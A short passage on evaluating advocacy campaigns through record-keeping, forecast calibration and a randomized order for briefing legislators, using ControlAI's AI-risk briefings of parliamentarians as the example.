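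During a campaign, an advocacy group should keep dated copies of everything it sends to officials and of the drafts it gets back, so that an independent reviewer can later compare them confidentially.

The forecasts can expose bad judgement over time, though they can't show the effect of a single campaign. A funder who gives each of 100 campaigns a 5 per cent chance of success should see about five succeed. If none succeed, or 15 do, the forecasts were probably quite inaccurate. Even five successes wouldn't prove that the campaigns caused them, because the chance without a campaign might also have been 5 per cent.

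A group could test whether its briefings cause politicians to act by choosing at random whom to brief first. ControlAI plans to work in every G7 country, so it could do this in parliaments where it has not yet started. In a parliament of 650 members, it could brief a random half in the first six months, then count how many members in each half had raised the risks of advanced AI in a debate or a written question. Signatures would be a poor measure, because only the briefed half would have had a meeting where someone asked them to sign. If 33 of the briefed members raised the subject and only 16 of the others did, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Briefed members might talk to colleagues who hadn't been briefed, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

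Such a test would delay some meetings, and a group that expects a vote next month may reasonably refuse to wait. But ControlAI could not have met every British lawmaker in its first six months, so choosing the order of meetings at random would have disrupted its work very little.
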